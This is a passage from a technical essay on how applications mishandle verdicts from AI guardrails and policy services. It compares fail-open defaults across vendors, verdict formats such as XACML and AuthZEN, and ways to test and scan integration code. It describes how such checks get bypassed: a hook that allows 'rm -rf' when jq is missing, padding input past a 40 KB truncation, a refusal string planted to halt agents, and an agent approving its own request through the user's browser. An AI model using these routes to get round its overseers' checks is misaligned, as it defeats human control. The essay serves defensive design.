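Ordinary hooks, though, still don't block by default when they fail, except by accident. On a Windows computer without Git Bash, a program that runs Unix-style commands, a failed hook can block the call even if nobody has changed `onFailure`. If the user later installs Git Bash, the same hook may start to allow calls when it fails. A developer who tested the hook only without Git Bash could wrongly expect it to block calls on a computer that has Git Bash.

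The setting also can't help when a script hides its own failure. Two of Anthropic's sample hooks block dangerous uses of `rm`, the command that deletes files. One of them works roughly like this:

```
command = use jq to read the command from the input
if command contains "rm -rf":
    deny
else:
    exit 0
```

`jq` is a separate program that reads structured data. If it isn't installed, the first line fails, but the script continues with an empty command. Empty text doesn't contain "rm -rf", so the hook exits with 0. Claude Code treats that as success and lets the deletion go ahead. Anthropic tells readers to install `jq` first, but a safer script would also check that it had read a command, and exit with 2 if it hadn't.

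Unusual input can trigger the same kind of failure. *Make hooks fail loudly*, a chapter in an online guide to Claude Code, says that hooks tend to break on the odd cases they were written to catch. In Shaw's test with a search limit of 10³⁰, for example, the policy would have denied the oversized number, but that number also kept the hook from consulting the policy.

### Defaults in other products

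Continuing when a check gives no answer is a common default elsewhere too. OpenAI publishes a library that runs safety checks around calls to its models. The *Quickstart* explains that if a check can't run, for example because the developer misspelt a model's name, the library reports `tripwire_triggered=False` and continues. It reports the same value when a check runs and finds nothing wrong. A spelling mistake could therefore disable a check permanently, and code that reads only this field would treat each call as having passed.

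OpenAI calls this behaviour "Fail-Safe Mode" and the stricter alternative "Fail-Secure Mode". The terms match those for electric door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that people can get out. But a developer could easily take "fail-safe" to mean that nothing unsafe gets through.

Mend, a security company, offers a similar library that also continues by default, but sets a separate field, `execution_failed`, to true. Arcjet, another vendor, warns that an "ALLOW" from a direct call to its service doesn't prove that any rules ran, and provides a function, `hasFailedOpen()`, to check for this. When Arcjet's code wraps an agent's tools instead, it denies any tool call that the service can't evaluate.

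Azure's content filter fails open as well. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered with status 200. The only sign is an error message inside an object named `content_filter_results`. On a second documentation page, Microsoft calls the object `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". Microsoft's example of an answer that passed the filter has no such object, so a program that looks under the wrong name would find nothing and treat an unfiltered answer as clean.

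NeuralTrust's gateway lets traffic through by default when the connection or the service fails, but it always blocks traffic if the service rejects the customer's credentials or the customer has exceeded a usage limit. Blocking at the limit is sensible because an attacker could otherwise use up the allowance with a flood of requests and then go unchecked. The gateway also blocks traffic if it can't mask sensitive text safely.

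| Product | When the check gives no answer | Sign of the failure | Stricter setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code hooks | Usually continues | Error notice for most failures | `onFailure: "block"` |
| OpenAI's library | Continues | None in the pass/fail field | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Mend's library | Continues | `execution_failed=True` | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Arcjet, direct call | Continues | `hasFailedOpen()` | The application must check |
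| Azure's content filter | Continues | Error object in the response | The application must check |
| NeuralTrust's gateway | Continues on connection and service errors | Not documented on the same page | `on_error` |

Vendors have a reason to prefer this default, because customers notice immediately when a product stops working but may never notice an unchecked request. Vendors also don't know what their customers' applications do, so a chatbot that recommends films and an agent that pays invoices would get the same setting.

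A check can also return an answer after seeing only part of the input. NeuralTrust can run on Amazon's CloudFront network, which at one of its two connection points passes on at most the first 40 kilobytes of a request. An attacker could fill those 40 kilobytes with harmless text and put the harmful part after them. CloudFront marks the requests it cuts short as truncated, and NeuralTrust tells developers to reject them or otherwise account for the missing part before relying on a verdict.

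### Choosing by what the action can do

During an outage, the company should fail closed when q, the share of harmful requests among those that get no answer from the check, is higher than the earlier blocking threshold, B/(A + B). With the earlier values of A and B, that threshold is 1 in 21. Severe harm favours failing closed because it raises A, the loss from allowing a harmful request, while being able to undo the action lowers A. If backups cut that loss from 100 to 10, the company should fail open unless more than a third of the unanswered requests are harmful.

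q depends on who can cause the failure. If users can break the check with a long or oddly formatted request, most requests that break it may be attacks, so the company's usual rate of harmful requests is not a reliable estimate of q. The code should fail closed on those requests, even for fairly minor actions. The usual rate is a fair estimate when the failure comes from a data centre outage that attackers can neither cause nor detect.

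For the company with the e-mail agent, the rule might work out like this:

| Action | If the check gives no answer |
| --- | --- |
| Look up opening hours | Go ahead and log the outage |
| Edit a document that keeps its old versions | Go ahead, and check the edit when the service returns |
| E-mail a customer's file to an outside address | Hold the e-mail and try the check again |
| Delete records or make a payment | Hold the action and alert someone |
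| Answer a customer who describes an emergency | Show a fixed message with the emergency number |

The last row covers cases where stopping is dangerous. Either a blank screen or an unchecked answer from a model could do harm, so the company needs a reply that it approved in advance. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data split between two places, so its developer has to decide beforehand where it can safely stop.

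Some specifications are stricter and never allow the check to fail open. This rule is simpler to audit, but it treats a film recommendation the same as a payment, and frequent stoppages tempt developers to remove the check.

The company could face the choice less often by using a stored list, as Chrome does. It could keep a copy of its most important rules inside the application, such as "never send account numbers outside", and apply them whenever the policy service doesn't respond. The copy would be cruder than the full policy and could go out of date. But those rules would still apply if an attacker took the service down, and the agent could carry on with work they clearly allow.

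## How can a verdict be designed so that careless code handles it safely?

A stored copy of the most important rules helps when the policy service is down, but when the service is up, the company's one-line test still sends the customer's file with the account numbers in it. The company can correct its own test. The designers of a policy service can't correct the code of every company that uses it, but they can choose a form of verdict that does much less damage when a developer reads only part of it.

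### XACML puts the duty on the enforcement point

XACML's four decisions are Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate, and a Permit or Deny can carry obligations. OASIS defines three kinds of enforcement point, which differ in what they do when the verdict is anything but a plain yes or no:

| Verdict | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit, with an obligation the code can't carry out | Block | Block | Allow |
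| Deny, with an obligation the code can't carry out | Allow | Block | Allow |
| NotApplicable or Indeterminate | Undefined | Block | Allow |

The base and deny-biased rule for a Permit would have protected the customer's file, because it forbids code from sending the e-mail if the code can't redact the account numbers or ask the user.

In the Deny row, a base enforcement point denies access "only if" it can carry out the attached obligation. If this rule is taken literally, code that can't report a forbidden request to a security officer has to let the request through. A user who drew up a similar comparison on an OASIS mailing list read the rule the same way. Deny-biased code is the only kind that blocks the request in every row.

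The rule works only if developers follow it. XACML 3.0 defines no standard obligations, so whoever writes the policy has to agree with whoever writes the enforcement point on what "redact" means. According to a reply on the OASIS list, if the code can't comply, the decision is still Permit and the decision point isn't notified.

Another contributor to the OASIS lists objected to the rule that code must refuse access when it can't carry out an obligation. His father had been in the operating room that weekend, and he imagined a hospital system refusing to show an earlier X-ray because it couldn't send a required e-mail. XACML 3.0 lets a policy author mark such a duty as advice, which the code may ignore, but the author still has to foresee the emergency.

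While an XACML decision point is combining rules, it can record whether a rule that failed could have produced a Permit, a Deny or either. The final response reports all three cases as Indeterminate, so the integration code can't use it to check whether the failed rule could have denied the request.

### Why AuthZEN kept a boolean

In January 2026, the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, approved a much smaller interface, *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), written by its AuthZEN working group. The vote was 81 to one, with 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). Under the specification, a verdict has one required field, `decision`, which is true or false. An optional field, `context`, can hold reasons, obligations or anything else, in whatever format the service chooses.

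The policy service could therefore return this for the customer's file:

```
decision:      true
context:
  obligations: redact account numbers
               user confirms
```

Code that reads only `decision` would send the e-mail. Under AuthZEN, an enforcement point that doesn't understand the context "MAY" reject a `true` decision, whereas XACML's base and deny-biased rules would require it to block.

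The AuthZEN working group asked in a subgroup's charter whether to add XACML's other two outcomes, and raised the concern that obligations would make enforcement points make their own decisions. Gazitt, a co-chair, explained in *OpenID AuthZEN, One Year In* (2024) that the group preferred a small interface because it wanted a "minimum viable spec" that made it trivial for developers to hand decisions to an outside engine. Existing engines already took roughly the same inputs and produced the same outputs, so agreement would come quickly. By May 2024 the group had tested 12 implementations that worked together.

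In March 2026, members argued in *Obligations and Advices* over how to add obligations. Babeanu (2026) gave the example of a true decision with an obligation that requires the user to pass a further identity check. The code must deny the request if it can't run the check or the user fails it. Gazitt (2026) wanted an optional extension in which each side first declares what it supports, because an enforcement point written for version 1.0 wouldn't recognize obligations. Babeanu thought this step was unnecessary, since an enforcement point must deny whatever it can't interpret.

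Babeanu's rule is simpler and would be good for new code. But it can't bind programs that are already running, and version 1.0 allows those programs to ignore the context. An obligation attached to "true" would have no effect on the older, more carelessly written programs that most need the protection.

Attaching the condition to "false" avoids this problem. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale do this in one of their examples, where a request that needs a stronger login gets a false decision, with the required login in the context. A draft extension, McGuinness's *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (2026), builds a procedure on this idea. It expresses "ask a person first" as a denial that includes an address for requesting approval. If someone approves, the integration code must not act on the approval directly. It has to resubmit the original question with the approval attached,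 and the decision point can still deny it, perhaps because the policy has changed.

The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that the group had adopted this extension as a working draft. In August, Baran (2026) wrote in *Not every authorization decision is allow or deny* that nothing yet implemented it. Baran was writing for Cerbos, which sells a policy engine with a similar feature. He argues that a bare denial puts policy back into applications, because each one needs its own copy of a rule such as "refunds above 500 go to a manager", and the copies stop matching when the limit changes.

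### Stricter rules for agents

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* defines five decisions (ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP and DEFER) and forbids any mode in which a failure bypasses the policy. If nobody resolves a deferred action in time, the system must deny it. Actions that depend on a deferred one must also wait, and if too many actions are waiting, the system denies new ones. AARM recommends, but does not require, denying a STEP_UP that nobody answers.

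These decisions would suit the customer's file better than a bare boolean, because MODIFY covers the redaction and STEP_UP covers the confirmation. But the file needs both, so the e-mail would probably have to go through the check twice.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype with three verdicts: PERMIT, PROHIBIT and DEFAULT-DENY. Any failure inside the engine, including a timeout or a crash, produces DEFAULT-DENY instead of an error, so developers don't have to remember to write an error handler. The drawback is that DEFAULT-DENY also covers actions for which the policy has no rule. A developer who sees it can't tell whether to try again later or ask for a policy change.

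AgenticRei lets an action run, then sends the agent the obligation along with the result. This order suits one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, in which an agent that installs software must notify the head of security. The system records a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. Redaction can't work this way, because the account numbers would have left the company before the agent learned it had to remove them.

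### Making the wrong code harder to write

A policy service usually comes with a client library, and the library's authors can make some mistakes difficult. One method is to give the verdict a type that forces the developer to handle every case:

```
match verdict:
    Allow:             send(email)
    AllowIf(duties):   send(apply(duties, email))
    Ask(question):     hold(email, question)
    Deny(reason):      show(reason)
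```

In a language such as Rust, the program won't compile if one of these lines is missing. The company's developer would have had to write something for `AllowIf`, and might have noticed the redaction. But the compiler checks only that the line exists. A developer in a hurry can still write `anything else: send(email)`, which has the same effect as the one-line test.

Conditional permission would be harder to overlook if it were a separate case instead of a form of "allow". In the Rust library shown in Docs.rs' *secure_authz 0.1.2*, an "allow" verdict contains a list of obligations, which may be empty. The library also has a shortcut, `is_allow()`. If the shortcut ignores the list, as its name suggests, a developer can write `if verdict.is_allow(): send(email)` and send the email without checking the obligations.

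The same library marks its verdict so that the compiler complains if the code ignores it:

```
check(email)        # warning: unused result
send(email)
```

Rust's unused-result warning catches a developer who calls the check and forgets to look at the result. Any use of the result silences the warning, even a careless one. The warning also doesn't help if the code never calls the check, which was Trillian's mistake with OpenSSL. Rust only warns by default, so the project also has to turn the warning into an error.

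A third protection deals with values that count as true by accident. Python lets a library decide what happens when code uses an object as a condition, so the verdict can refuse:

```
class Verdict:
    when used as true or false:
        raise "compare verdict.decision by name"
```

If a verdict raises an error whenever code tests it as true or false, `if check(email): send(email)` crashes before the e-mail is sent. This protection doesn't cover code that tests the text inside the verdict. `if verdict.decision:` is still true for "deny", because any non-empty string counts as true.

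Careful naming also helps. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes the values `allow`, `allow_with_signoff` and `deny`. Code that searches for the word "allow" finds it in `allow_with_signoff` and goes ahead without the signature. A name such as `signoff_required` would avoid this. A true-or-false field is safer when false means block, because most languages treat an empty field as false. If the field is missing, code that tests `allowed` stops, while code that tests `blocked` carries on. False means block in AuthZEN's `decision`, but it means continue in `tripwire_triggered` from OpenAI's library.

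The last of these protections is to treat an unknown value as the strictest known one:

```
if verdict.decision not in ["allow", "ask", "deny"]:
    verdict.decision = "deny"
```

Blocking a call when the code doesn't recognize the decision would fix the 16-line algorithm from *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, which sends such calls through to the tool. AARM applies the same principle to data. If no rule or label shows how sensitive some data is, the system must give it the highest sensitivity level in use.

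Forcing developers to handle every case conflicts with being able to add new values without breaking their programs. The secure_authz library marks its verdict type as open-ended to allow such additions, so Rust requires outside code to include a line for "anything else". When a later version adds "defer", those programs still compile, and nobody has to think about the new value. What happens to a deferred e-mail depends on what each developer wrote in the catch-all line, so the library's examples should block there.

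Strict defaults can also do damage. If a service adds a harmless value such as "allow and log", every program that doesn't recognize it will start blocking, and some customers will remove the check in response. Perhaps for this reason, another Rust type on Docs.rs treats Indeterminate as a denial only "in strict mode", so its safety depends on a setting.

Except for careful naming, these protections work only inside a program that uses the library. The verdict travels from the service to the program as plain text, and if a gateway reduces it to true or false on the way, the library can't protect the detail that was removed.

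### Withholding the message

A service can go further and keep back the thing that careless code would misuse. Suppose the policy service holds the e-mail and hands over a redacted copy only after the user has confirmed:

```
reply = policy.prepare(email_id)
if reply.message exists:
    send(reply.message)
```

A developer who ignores every other field can send nothing until both conditions are met, and then can send only the safe version. Claude's refusals work partly this way, because an empty `content` field leaves a careless program with no harmful answer to show.

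Withholding is weaker if the integration code already has the original. The company's agent read the customer's file to write the e-mail, so it can still call `send(email)` with the account numbers included. Withholding works best for content that the service itself produces or stores. It also requires trusting the policy service with the customer's data.

### Tying an approval to one action

When a user approves an e-mail, the approval should cover that recipient and that attachment, and nothing else:

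```
approval = ask_user(email)
send(email, approval)    # mail server checks that they match
```

Without such a link, code could store one approval and attach it to every later e-mail. Baran warns that a reused approval becomes the permanent permission the design was meant to avoid.

McGuinness's draft links a denial to the later approval request using an expiry time and either a signed token or an identifier for the original check. In his example, the expiry time is ten minutes after the denial. The integration code passes both values back unchanged when it requests approval, so the approval service can confirm that the request matches a real and recent denial.

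A careless policy author can still make the link too loose. By default, the link covers who is acting, what they want to do and what they want to do it to. Anything in the request's `context` counts only if the decision point lists it. If the company puts the recipient's address in `context` and doesn't list it, a user's approval to send a file to the auditor would also cover sending it to a stranger. Listing too much makes the link too tight. If the list includes the time of day, no approval will match, because the time will have changed by the second request.

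The comparison also needs to happen somewhere that the careless code doesn't control. If `send` ignores its second argument, the approval is decoration.

### What the service can enforce itself

The mail server in that example enforces the rule itself. RFC 9700 takes the same approach to logins, where the provider rejects a mismatched secret even if the app's developer forgot to check it. Anthropic's built-in fallback is another example, because developers don't have to write code that chooses another model for each refusal category.

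A service can enforce only what passes through it. Anthropic controls which model answers, but not what the application does with the answer. Gemini can stop an agent's next step if a `safety_acknowledgement` is missing, but it can't undo a click the application has already made without approval. Only the mail server, or a gateway in front of it, can guarantee that the customer's file isn't sent out with unredacted account numbers.

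A service that receives a confirmation also can't detect whether a person gave it or code generated it. Stricter checking of the message doesn't help, because the integration code writes the message either way.

The approval therefore has to reach the service by a route that the integration code doesn't control. In McGuinness's procedure, the approver deals with a separate service, which issues the approval, and the integration code only carries it. The company's policy service could similarly send the user a link to a page that requires their own login. This is more secure than a `confirmed` field, but it doesn't prove that a human made the decision. McGuinness allows the approver to be automated, and an agent that operates the user's browser could open the link and click "Approve". Asking on the user's phone would prevent that, but each question would take more effort.

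### Would fewer values be safer?

Every value and condition in a verdict is something that a developer can mishandle, so a plain yes or no might do less harm in practice. The earlier cost example can test this. It has 10,000 requests, and the best policy asks a person about 900 of them. The table compares three designs, where careless code means code that sends on anything except "deny" or reads only the true-or-false field:

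| Design | Cost with careful code | Cost with careless code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no check | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| "Ask" as a separate value | 2,800 | 10,000 |
| "Ask" as a denial with details | 2,800 | 5,050 |

The worry about richer verdicts is reasonable, because if all customers have the same traffic and costs, a separate "ask" value is worse on average than a yes-or-no check once more than 31% of them are careless. Sending "ask" as a denial avoids this problem in this example, since careless customers do no worse than with a yes-or-no check and careful ones save 2,250.

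However, this result depends on the assumed numbers. If the middle group had a 2% chance of harm instead of 10%, a yes-or-no check would let those requests through, at a total cost of 2,800. Sending "ask" as a denial would cost careful customers 2,080 and careless ones 5,410, because careless code would block hundreds of harmless requests. The yes-or-no check would therefore have the lower average cost if more than 22% of customers were careless.

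Still, users complain about wrongly blocked requests, so the developer finds the fault, an advantage the totals don't show. When an e-mail goes out with the account numbers in it, nobody complains until someone misuses them.

### A minimal verdict

These comparisons suggest a format with four fields. It is a proposal, and no one has tested it with developers.

- `allowed` is true only if the code may perform exactly this action now, with nothing left to do first. In every other case it is false.
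- `next` accompanies a false and describes what could change it: "change" (submit an altered version), "confirm" (a person must approve), "retry" (the service couldn't reach a verdict) or "stop".
- `reason` is a short code from a published list.
- `action` is a fingerprint of the exact action that the service judged.

"Change" comes with the altered version, and "confirm" with a link to a page where the user can see the action and approve it. The customer's file would need three checks. When the agent submits the original e-mail, the reply is:

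```
allowed:  false
next:     "change"       # redacted copy attached
reason:   "personal_data"
action:   "a41"
```

The agent submits the redacted copy and gets "confirm". After the user approves it on the linked page, the agent requests another verdict, and `allowed` is now true, but only for the redacted copy. Three calls are slower than one, but the delay hardly matters because the e-mail has to wait for the user's approval anyway.

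Most of this fits into AuthZEN 1.0, with the extra fields in `context`. The addition is the promise that "true" never carries a condition. The shortest test a developer is likely to write, `if reply.allowed: send(email)`, is then the safe one. Here is how code that contains only that test would fare against the six ways of losing meaning:

| Loss | What the careless code does | What can still go wrong |
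| --- | --- | --- |
| Several values merge into two | Sends only on an unconditional yes | Legitimate e-mails stay unsent |
| A value changes type | Works while `allowed` is a real true-or-false value | If a wrapper turns it into text, Python treats "false" as true |
| The code drops a condition | Blocks until the condition is met | Duties that follow the action need another mechanism |
| The code drops the reason | Still sends or blocks correctly | The user doesn't learn what to fix |
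| The code reads a missing answer as an answer | Blocks, because an empty field counts as false | The log may show a denial that no one made |
| The code answers for a person | Can't, because no field accepts a confirmation | An agent with the user's login could approve its own request |

Careless code could still defeat the format by sending the message unless `next` is "stop", which would ignore both conditions, as the company's code does now. Code could also submit the redacted copy, receive "true" and then send the original, which is still in memory under a similar name. The fingerprint catches this only if the mail server compares it with the message it receives.

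Duties that come after an action don't fit either. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a compliance officer must log each access to a regulated dataset within 60 seconds. The policy service could write the entry itself, or refuse the officer's next request until the entry exists. A reason that is too precise can also help an attacker. As Baran points out, "requires approval from the account owner" reveals that the account exists, so the published codes should be fairly general.

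The format has no place for a score, so the service has to apply the customer's thresholds before it answers. A company's own policy engine can do this because the company wrote the policy. A moderation service with thousands of customers can do it only if each one supplies its thresholds in advance. Without them, a film archive and a children's site would get the same `allowed` value for the same frame of a war film.

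## How can careless integration be found and stopped before it does harm?

Integration code can mishandle even a well-designed verdict, and many services will keep returning the riskier kinds. The company with the e-mail agent therefore has to look for faults in its own integration code, because ordinary use won't reveal them soon enough. If the policy service times out once in 1,000 requests, a developer who tries 50 requests by hand has about a 5% chance of seeing a timeout. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 requests, and someone still has to notice what the code did when the timeout occurred.

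### Harmless inputs that set off a check

Virus detections are rare, so antivirus makers agreed on a harmless file that triggers one. The EICAR test file consists of 68 printable characters, and most antivirus products react to it as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. EICAR also offers the file inside one or two layers of zip archive, so that users can see how deep their scanner looks. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) describes the file as a way to check that security software is installed and active. The file can't show how well a product recognises real malware, but that hardly matters for integration code, where the test is of what happens after a detection.

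Certificate authorities have to provide test cases too. Let's Encrypt, one of the authorities that browsers trust, hosts three test sites for each of its root certificates: one valid, one expired and one revoked. The revoked site is the easiest to get wrong, according to McPherrin (2026), in *The difficulty of making sure your website is broken*. The authority could forget to revoke the certificate, or could let the revoked certificate expire. In the second case, a program that checks only dates would reject the site and appear to check revocation as well. PayPal's developers could have been misled in the same way by testing their fix with a self-signed certificate. A test input should have exactly one thing wrong with it. (People who work on Firefox and Chrome also maintain a public set of faulty sites for checking browser warnings by hand.)

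Anthropic's 2025 documentation gave developers a fixed string that made Claude refuse, so they could test how their code handled refusals without writing anything harmful. The current version of the page, *Handle streaming refusals*, no longer includes it, and Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*.

The string had worked anywhere in the prompt, so an attacker who got it into a support ticket or a log that an agent would read could stop the agent. If the application kept the text in its conversation history, every later request would fail too. EICAR's much stricter rule requires the 68 characters to come at the start of the file, with nothing after them except a little whitespace, so a document that merely quotes them shouldn't set off a scanner.

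The payments company Stripe avoids the problem by keeping its test inputs in a sandbox, separate from real payments. These inputs also test more than whether a payment is allowed or blocked. Stripe's fraud filter grades payments by risk, and its test card numbers include one rated "elevated" risk, one rated "highest" risk that the shop's rules may or may not block, and one rated "highest" risk that is always blocked. An AI service could similarly offer one test input for each refusal category, one for a refusal with no category, and one for a refusal halfway through an answer.

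A developer can test how integration code handles each verdict by replacing the policy service with a stand-in that returns any verdict on demand. This works because the code responds to the verdict, not to the e-mail that led to it. But the developer also writes the stand-in. If they wrongly believe that a refusal arrives as an error, the stand-in will return an error, their code will handle it, and the test will pass. Saved copies of real responses or test inputs from the provider would expose the misunderstanding.

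### Sending values that mean nothing

A service may add verdicts after a developer has finished testing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* contains a sample function that handles five stop reasons by name, including refusals, and treats anything else as a normal answer. Anthropic has since added a stop reason for answers that fill the model's context window. A program with the same default but no case for this stop reason would present a cut-off answer as complete.

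TLS had a related problem. When a program opens a connection, it sends the server lists of the options it supports, and the server chooses from them. Servers must ignore options they don't recognise, but some reject the connection instead. Nobody notices as long as every program sends familiar options, so the bug spreads. Years later, a new option fails on so many servers that nobody can introduce it.

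The remedy, known as GREASE, is to send unfamiliar options all the time. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (RFC 8701; Benjamin, 2020) reserves a set of values that will never mean anything. Clients, such as browsers, can include some of these values in their lists. A server should ignore them, and one that doesn't will fail at once, while its developers can still fix it easily. The reserved values are scattered across the available range, and clients should pick them at random, which discourages server developers from writing an exception for them. But if a client changed its choice on every connection, it might fail only some of the time, and automatic retries would hide the fault. Benjamin therefore suggests keeping the same choice for a period, such as one software release.

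A policy service could similarly return an occasional meaningless decision, such as `reserved_7`, but the receiver would need a different rule. A TLS server can ignore an unknown option because it has others to choose from, whereas a verdict is the policy service's only answer. Code that receives `reserved_7` should therefore hold the e-mail, just as a TLS client must end the connection when the server chooses an option the client doesn't know.

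To do this safely, the service would use reserved values only when the real verdict was an unconditional "allow". Careless code that sent the e-mail anyway would then do no more harm than usual, while careful code would hold the e-mail, ask again, and get the real verdict. In the earlier cost example, the best policy allows 9,000 of the 10,000 requests, so returning a reserved value for one in 1,000 of those would delay nine e-mails. At a cost of 1 each, the delays would add 9 to the total cost of 2,800.

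The harder problem is finding out who failed the test. In TLS, a faulty server breaks the connection and somebody complains. With verdicts, careless code carries on while careful code stops, so the service can't identify the failures unless it can also find out whether the e-mail went out. The customers who noticed the test would be those who handled it correctly, and some might respond by writing an exception for reserved values or switching the test off. Starting in a sandbox, or with customers who have agreed to the test, would be safer.

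### What a code scanner can find

Unlike testing, a *static analyser* checks code without running it. *CryptoGuard* (Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes the analyser used for two of the earlier counts of vulnerable Android apps. It starts from a sensitive point in a Java program, such as where the program supplies an encryption key, and traces where the value came from. If the key is a constant in the code, the analyser reports it.

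On 46 Apache projects, CryptoGuard raised 1,295 alerts, and Rahaman and colleagues confirmed 1,277 of them by hand, or 98.6%. They also built a set of test programs and compared four tools on the six rules that all of them covered. In the harder programs, a value passes through several functions or is stored in a field before the program uses it. The table shows the share of misuses that each tool found:

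| Tool | Simple programs (14 misuses) | Harder programs (42 misuses) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CryptoGuard | 100% | 100% |
| Coverity | 93% | 17% |
| SpotBugs | 93% | 7% |
| CrySL | 71% | 24% |

CryptoGuard's creators also wrote the test programs, so its perfect score is not surprising. When they tested all 16 of its rules, it missed 11 misuses. The other tools' results are more informative. Integration code often passes a verdict through a wrapper and several functions, and three of the four tools missed most of the faults in code structured this way.

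Later tests of CryptoGuard gave worse results. In *Industrial Experience of Finding Cryptographic Vulnerabilities in Large-scale Codebases* (2020), only 22 of its 69 alerts (32%) on eleven codebases were correct. One rule, about weak random numbers, produced all 47 false alarms, and the 21 alerts from other rules were all correct. Two of CryptoGuard's creators co-wrote the study, which presents another scanner, Parfait, that raised no false alarms. For *Why Crypto-detectors Fail* (2021), Ami, Cooper and colleagues planted more than 20,000 variations of known mistakes in real programs and ran nine scanners on them. They found 19 undocumented flaws in the scanners, some trivial. CryptoGuard recognised the obsolete cipher "DES" but not "des", although Java accepts both.

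Several of CryptoGuard's rules carry over to verdicts almost unchanged. One checks whether a program uses the result of a host-name check in a condition. Another looks for certificate checks that never raise an error, including a case in a finance app where the code called the real check and then ignored the error it raised. The search for constants would also suit confirmations, because a constant "true" that reaches the field `confirmed` is the same pattern as a constant that reaches an encryption key. Judging from how these rules work, a scanner for safety verdicts could probably do the following:

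| Fault in the integration code | Could a scanner find it? |
| --- | --- |
| Calls the check but never uses the result | Yes |
| Catches an error from the check and carries on | Yes |
| Treats the text "deny" as a truth value | Yes, if it knows that the field holds text |
| Tests for one value and lets all others through | Yes, if it has a list of the service's values |
| Never reads the conditions | Usually, unless a wrapper hides them |
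| Confirms automatically, like Google's placeholder | Often, by tracing the constant |
| Uses a threshold that doesn't fit its traffic | No, because that depends on the data |
| Relies on a gateway that has removed the detail | No, because the loss happens elsewhere |

CogniCrypt, another scanner, works from descriptions of correct use and reports anything that departs from them. This might suit code that handles safety verdicts better than a list of known mistakes would, since there are far fewer right ways than wrong ways to handle a confirmation request. The drawback is that it can produce many warnings. *CrySL* (2017), which introduces the language for these descriptions, reports misuses in 96% of 4,071 Android apps that used Java's standard cryptography interface. The language can only classify a use as secure or insecure, so developers can't tell from the warnings which to fix first.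 Its designers wanted to add finer grades.

A developer may also be unable to fix what a scanner finds, because the fault may be in a library. About 95% of the faults CryptoGuard found in Android apps were in libraries. For AI services, the maintainers of wrapper libraries should probably be the first to run such a scanner, because one fix in a library reaches every application that updates it.

### What an app store could enforce

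Google Play's filter for unsafe certificate code stopped only two of the 18 faulty apps that Oltrogge and colleagues submitted. One ignored every certificate error in an embedded web page, but Google Play accepted the same code once the researchers put it behind a debugging switch. The other contained an old version of a crash-reporting library whose faulty code the app never ran. These rejections don't suggest that the filter caught the worst cases.

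No published before-and-after measurement isolates the filter's effect. The filter may have deterred some developers or persuaded library maintainers to fix their code. But *Okara* found in 2026 that 22% of the apps it tested were still vulnerable, and the median vulnerable app had been so for more than 1,300 days. The sample includes apps from both Google Play and a Chinese store, so the 22% can't be attributed entirely to failures of Google's filter.

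An AI provider is less able than an app store to find careless integrations because it doesn't receive its customers' code. It can judge an integration only by the requests it observes.

### Contracts and the law

Providers can write rules into their contracts, as Google Cloud does when it bans bypassing human confirmation. Google can't tell who or what confirmed an action, so a clause like this matters mainly after an accident, when lawyers ask who was responsible.

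The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must supply instructions that help customers interpret the system's output, and design the system so that a person can understand it, overrule it and stop it. The company that uses the system must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. Component suppliers must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, which could include the meaning of each verdict. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

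An agent that answers account queries probably isn't high-risk, so these duties may never apply to the company in the example. Where they do apply, most providers assess their own compliance, and a regulator reading the documents would not find a one-line test that ignores conditions. The duty on certificate authorities is easier to check, because anyone can visit the test sites and see whether the revoked certificate is revoked. A rule requiring AI services to publish working test inputs for every verdict would have the same advantage.

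### A test plan for the e-mail agent

The company can test its own code with a stand-in for the policy service that returns a chosen verdict and a stand-in for the mail server that records each message without delivering it. Whether the test passes depends on the recorded messages, because the agent's own log may be wrong. UK AISI uses a similar safeguard in Inspect. When the refusal option is on, a sandboxed agent that gets a refusal fails that test case, however it handles the error.

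| Policy service returns | Correct result | Result of the company's one-line test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | The e-mail goes out unchanged | Correct |
| Deny | No e-mail | Correct |
| Allow, redact account numbers | The e-mail goes out without the numbers | Sends the numbers |
| Allow, user confirms; the user agrees | The e-mail goes out after the user agrees | Sends without asking |
| Allow, user confirms; the user declines or doesn't reply | No e-mail | Sends without asking |
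| Allow, with the unknown condition `reserved_3` | No e-mail, and an alert | Sends |
| The unknown decision `reserved_7` | No e-mail, and an alert | Sends |
| No answer | The code holds the e-mail, tries again and raises an alert | Sends |

The one-line test passes the two cases that a developer would naturally try and fails the other six. If the company uses a gateway or a wrapper library, the tests should run through it, since it may drop a condition. The company should also rerun the tests whenever it updates any of these parts.

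Before releasing a change, the company can replay last month's verdicts through the new code and compare the output with what the old code sent. Stripe offers something similar for fraud rules by showing a shop which past payments a new rule would have matched.

After release, the company should compare the verdicts that the policy service issued with the e-mails that the mail server sent:

```
for each e-mail sent outside the company:
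    find the verdict for that exact message
    if there is none, or it did not permit sending:
        raise an alarm
for each e-mail that a verdict permitted:
    if the mail server never sent it:
        add it to a list for review
```

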